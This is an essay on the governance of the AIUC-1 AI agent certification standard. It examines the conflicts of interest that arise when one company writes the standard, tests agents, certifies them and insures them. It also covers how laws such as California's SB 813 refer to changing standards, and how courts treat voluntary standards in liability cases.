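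Interpretations of a standard are quicker to issue than amendments and easier to abuse. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive at its main competitor was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman replied in a letter, suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the letter to customers. Although the full committee had never voted on the letter, the Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

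If an auditor asks the owner of an agent standard whether "user input" includes bug reports, an adviser who works for one vendor could word the answer so that a rival's design fails. Publishing every interpretation, along with the names and employers of the people who drafted it, would make this easier to spot.

A public agency has to follow its government. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. An elected government may set such priorities, but the instruction wasn't based on new test results or incidents, and a later government could reverse it. Companies that build procedures around the framework have to allow for it changing after an election as well as when technology changes.

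Members of a consortium may also have interests that outsiders don't share. For example, the five card companies that founded the PCI Security Standards Council lose money to fraud, while merchants pay for much of the compliance. Even a vote among members may not be final. Certificate issuers rejected shorter certificate lifetimes, but browser makers imposed them anyway.

### AIUC's four roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It described most of this arrangement in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

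In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls this chain of incentives his most consequential concern. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. As author, AIUC gains customers if more vendors can meet the requirements. As tester, it delays its own sale whenever an agent fails. As insurer, it may want requirements that vendors find easy to breach, because a breach can justify refusing a claim. These incentives don't all favour leniency, and they aren't evidence that AIUC has misused its position.

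The vendors that advise AIUC also have a stake in what its standard requires. Mindgard names UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical input, and the unofficial wiki page *AIUC-1* lists both as certificate holders. Companies that build agents know which requirements would work in practice, but they may favour safeguards they already have.

Zeltser compares AIUC with credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides more direct evidence that payment affects judgement. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and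 the difference disappeared.

AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money directly when a certified agent caused a loss, whereas a rating agency did not when a bond failed. How much this protects buyers depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, which covers data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations. If those insurers pay most of a claim, AIUC's own loss could be small.

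A simple inequality shows what matters. Let *E* be the extra insured loss to expect each year if AIUC certifies a weak agent, *u* the chance that the vendor buys insurance from AIUC, and *s* the share of the loss that AIUC keeps. Let *G* be what AIUC earns from the vendor. Certifying the weak agent costs AIUC money only if

*u* × *s* × *E* > *G*.

Suppose *E* is $500,000, half of certified vendors buy insurance, and AIUC keeps 10% of the losses. AIUC's expected loss is then $25,000, so if it earns $60,000 from the vendor, it profits from a bad decision to certify the agent. The insurance would discourage that decision only if AIUC kept at least 24% of the losses.

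The inequality leaves out AIUC's reputation and the insurers behind it, who have their own reason to check its work and could withdraw. It also leaves out the limit on what a young company can lose. AIUC launched with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025), so a $100 million claim could do it little more harm than one that used up its capital. An insurer also pays only for harm its policies cover, so AIUC may lose nothing if a coding agent writes insecure code that injures someone outside the contract.

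In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC itself, because if its testers overlook an attack, every agent it has certified may be vulnerable to it at once. Many simultaneous claims are more dangerous to an insurer than scattered ones, so AIUC has a strong reason to keep its tests current, as long as it bears enough of the losses itself.

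### What evidence would decide the matter

AIUC could answer part of the criticism by publishing four figures: the share of losses it keeps, the share of certified vendors it insures, the number of applicants that fail or withdraw, and the number of certificates it suspends after a retest. Because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before the audit, a low failure count could mean either that this help works or that the tests are easy.

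An outside team could also retest certified agents chosen at random. If a fifth of them had a serious weakness that AIUC had missed, a team able to detect such weaknesses would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 agents (1 − 0.8^20). But a skilled team may find something wrong with almost any agent, so it should also test similar uncertified agents for comparison, without knowing which agents are certified.

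*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors. Some industrial plants continued to hire their own pollution auditors. Others received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and independent inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

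A vendor seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its own auditor, much as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. AIUC could instead assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee from a pool. That would not change AIUC's own roles, so it would also need outsiders to recheck some of its test results.

Brundage and colleagues, including two contributors from AIUC, recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between industry and audit jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. This body would write its own standards, but the government would have to approve them.

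AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* takes a view closer to AIUC's. It argues that a verifier whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and recommends compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests are a cleaner example of this idea, because the insurers that fund the institute pay for crashes, and carmakers don't pay for their ratings. AIUC collects money from the vendors it assesses, so the comparison only partly supports its case.

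### When a law refers to a text that changes

Governments often write private standards into law instead of drafting their own. This gives the standard's owner some influence over the law, and how much depends on which version the law adopts.

When a US federal agency incorporates an outside standard into a rule "by reference", 1 CFR 51.1 limits it to the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. Later amendments are not included, so the agency has to change its rule to adopt a newer edition. If that took eighteen months, AIUC would issue about six new versions of AIUC-1 in the meantime.

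Fixed editions can stay in force for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took much of its rule on flammable liquids from a fire code of 1969, and later editions of that code did not automatically replace the text. OSHA does not penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well, but it does not require them to switch. A fixed edition of an agent standard would have the same weakness, since a vendor could lawfully keep a filter that attackers had long since learned to defeat.

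Automatic adoption avoids this by giving the owner power to change the law. In 1996, Pennsylvania required doctors to measure injured workers' impairment using the "most recent" edition of an American Medical Association guide. The result could limit how long a worker received benefits, so the association could change what injured workers received by changing its method, without a vote by any legislator. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's supreme court struck down the requirement as an unlawful transfer of lawmaking power. The legislature responded the next year by naming one edition.

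A law that adopted "the current version of AIUC-1" could face a stronger form of the same objection, because AIUC could create a legal duty for every agent vendor in a state and then sell them insurance and certificates.

Automatic adoption is less troubling where compliance is optional. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programme follows a listed framework, such as NIST's. When the owner of a framework revises it, companies have one year to conform. A company that ignores the revision loses the defence but does not break the law. If Ohio added AIUC-1 to its list, a company would have about four revisions to prepare for at any time, each with its own deadline.

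In the EU, a privately drafted harmonised standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Each citation covers a particular edition, so a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, and the old one can keep its effect until the Commission withdraws the reference. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private organisation drafts it. The Commission therefore has good reason to check each text closely, but its checks add to the delays that have already affected the AI Act's standards.

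An agency could keep this check and limit the delay by promising to accept or reject each new version within, say, 60 days. Even then, a standard revised every quarter would keep the agency's reviewers busy for two months out of every three. It would do better to put the stable purposes into law and review only the list of accepted methods, much as the FAA does for small aeroplanes.

### Who sets the criteria in California

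Successive drafts of California's SB 813 contained several answers to this question before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the drafts, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June 2026 version.

| Version | Who would set the audit criteria | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Private certifiers, under a plan the state approves | Certification is a defence against liability |
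| Amended draft | The same | The court presumes reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state commission of seven, with a review at least once a year | None specified for passing an audit |
| Enacted law | Private verifiers propose their own methods | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Legislators removed the commission and its state-written standards from the bill on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still considered the bill premature. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". Each applicant submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", with no set interval, and consult working groups that include AI safety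 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

A verifier can update its tests without waiting for the state. The law requires it to report changes once a year, so the agency might not hear of a weaker test for almost twelve months unless it asks for earlier notice. In an early draft, the California Legislature's *SB 813* would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's status if new technology had made its methods obsolete. The enacted law does not list obsolete methods among the grounds for suspension that the agency must consider, though it does list doubts about a verifier's competence.

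The law permits verifiers to charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. If AIUC applied, the agency would have to decide how this rule treats a company that can sell insurance to a vendor only after the vendor passes.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct "covered" audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Each auditor files its own operating procedure, which refers to standards from bodies such as ISO and NIST. The audit criteria can therefore change when one of those bodies revises its standard or when the auditor rewrites its procedure.

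AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. AIUC helps vendors fix weaknesses and then tests the result, which would be hard to reconcile with that ban if its testing counted as a covered audit. But an ordinary AIUC-1 certification may fall outside the law because it is meant to reassure customers rather than show compliance with state law.

Neither law requires an AI company to undergo an audit. Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines on 18 September, so the agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice on whether verifiers should check frontier developers' safety frameworks and work at the developers' laboratories.

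Other governments are considering similar arrangements. AI Frontiers describes a Connecticut pilot with up to five verifiers and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. (The essay also says SB 813 failed, but only the liability shield did.)

Executives of leading AI companies met President Trump at the end of September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Companies that regulate themselves can change their commitments without the public procedure that changing a law requires. An outside auditor adds little if the company can choose both the auditor and the criteria.

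### Voluntary standards as evidence in court

A standard can affect a lawsuit even if no law mentions it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that followed the practice can cite it in its defence, and a plaintiff can cite a company's departure from it, but neither fact settles the case. Courts often give published safety standards similar weight, though they differ on when to admit them as evidence.

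The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Suppose a coding agent gets its certificate in January, researchers publish a new attack in March, and the standard's owner adds a safeguard against it in April. In June, the agent leaks a customer's passwords through that attack. The vendor can cite its certificate, which may still be valid, but the customer can cite the April version as evidence that the vendor knew, or should have known, what to do. A certificate under an old version therefore protects the vendor less with each revision, even if AIUC's rules let the vendor wait until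 renewal to meet the new requirements.

SB 813's formula, "relevant to, but not conclusive of", comes close to this ordinary rule. It may still help a company by ensuring that the court hears about the audit, but it could also hurt a company that never fixed a fault the audit found, since that audit is relevant too.

The owner of a standard can be held liable for updating it too slowly. In August 1984, William Snyder received a blood transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey and contracted HIV. No test for the virus was on the market, but blood banks could have used a hepatitis test to screen out many risky donors. The American Association of Blood Banks, whose voluntary standards most blood banks followed, had not recommended this. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the state's supreme court upheld a jury's finding that the association was 30% responsible.

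Other US courts have found that standards bodies owed no such duty, for instance because they had no control over the companies that used their standards. AIUC has more control than most, since it also tests the products and issues the certificates. The risk of liability gives AIUC a reason to act on warnings. But that risk also gives a standard's owner a reason to keep quiet about warnings it chose not to act on, because its records could become evidence.

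### Protections and the delay each adds

Five protections would make a standard's owner easier to hold to account. The comment period comes from ANSI and DIACC rules, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Protection | Misuse it makes harder | Added delay per revision |
|---|---|---|
| A public changelog of every addition, edit and removal | Loosening a requirement without telling buyers | Hours |
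| Stated reasons, with the interests of whoever proposed the change | Favouring one vendor's product | A few days |
| A 30-day comment period with written answers | Ignoring small vendors and outside researchers | Six to seven weeks |
| Emergency changes that expire | Making a hasty rule permanent | None at first |
| Separation of author and assessor | Writing or marking the test to suit sales | One to three weeks while the assessor learns the new text |

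AIUC could publish a changelog for the next revision of its standard, with the reasons for the changes, at almost no cost. The changelog should show removals as prominently as additions and let readers compare the old and new wording of each requirement. If AIUC relaxed the coding agent's network rule because most vendors found it inconvenient, buyers could see the change and the reason.

A comment period is hard to fit into AIUC's thirteen-week update cycle. If AIUC spent four weeks drafting, 30 days taking comments and two weeks answering them, vendors would have less than three weeks to prepare before the new version was due, which is too little time to do much. AIUC could solve this by having each version take effect one quarter after publication, about six months after drafting began. Testers could still add new attacks at any time, since AIUC can't put secret attacks out for comment.

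Six months is too long if attackers are already using a new method, so the owner needs an emergency procedure. When workers face grave danger, OSHA can issue a temporary standard that takes effect at once, and it then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. If an agent standard's emergency requirements also lapse after six months, the owner should not be able to renew them without a comment period. Otherwise it could avoid comments indefinitely by calling every change an emergency.

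Having different organizations write the standard and assess agents would change AIUC's business the most. AIUC could keep writing the standard and offering insurance but leave testing and certification to independent laboratories, so it could no longer pass a weak agent to make a sale. It would update the standard somewhat more slowly, because its own testers can tell the people who write it about a new attack the same day. The laboratories could make up for this by reporting new attacks to AIUC every week. They would also need copies of the secret tests, and each additional laboratory would make a leak more likely.
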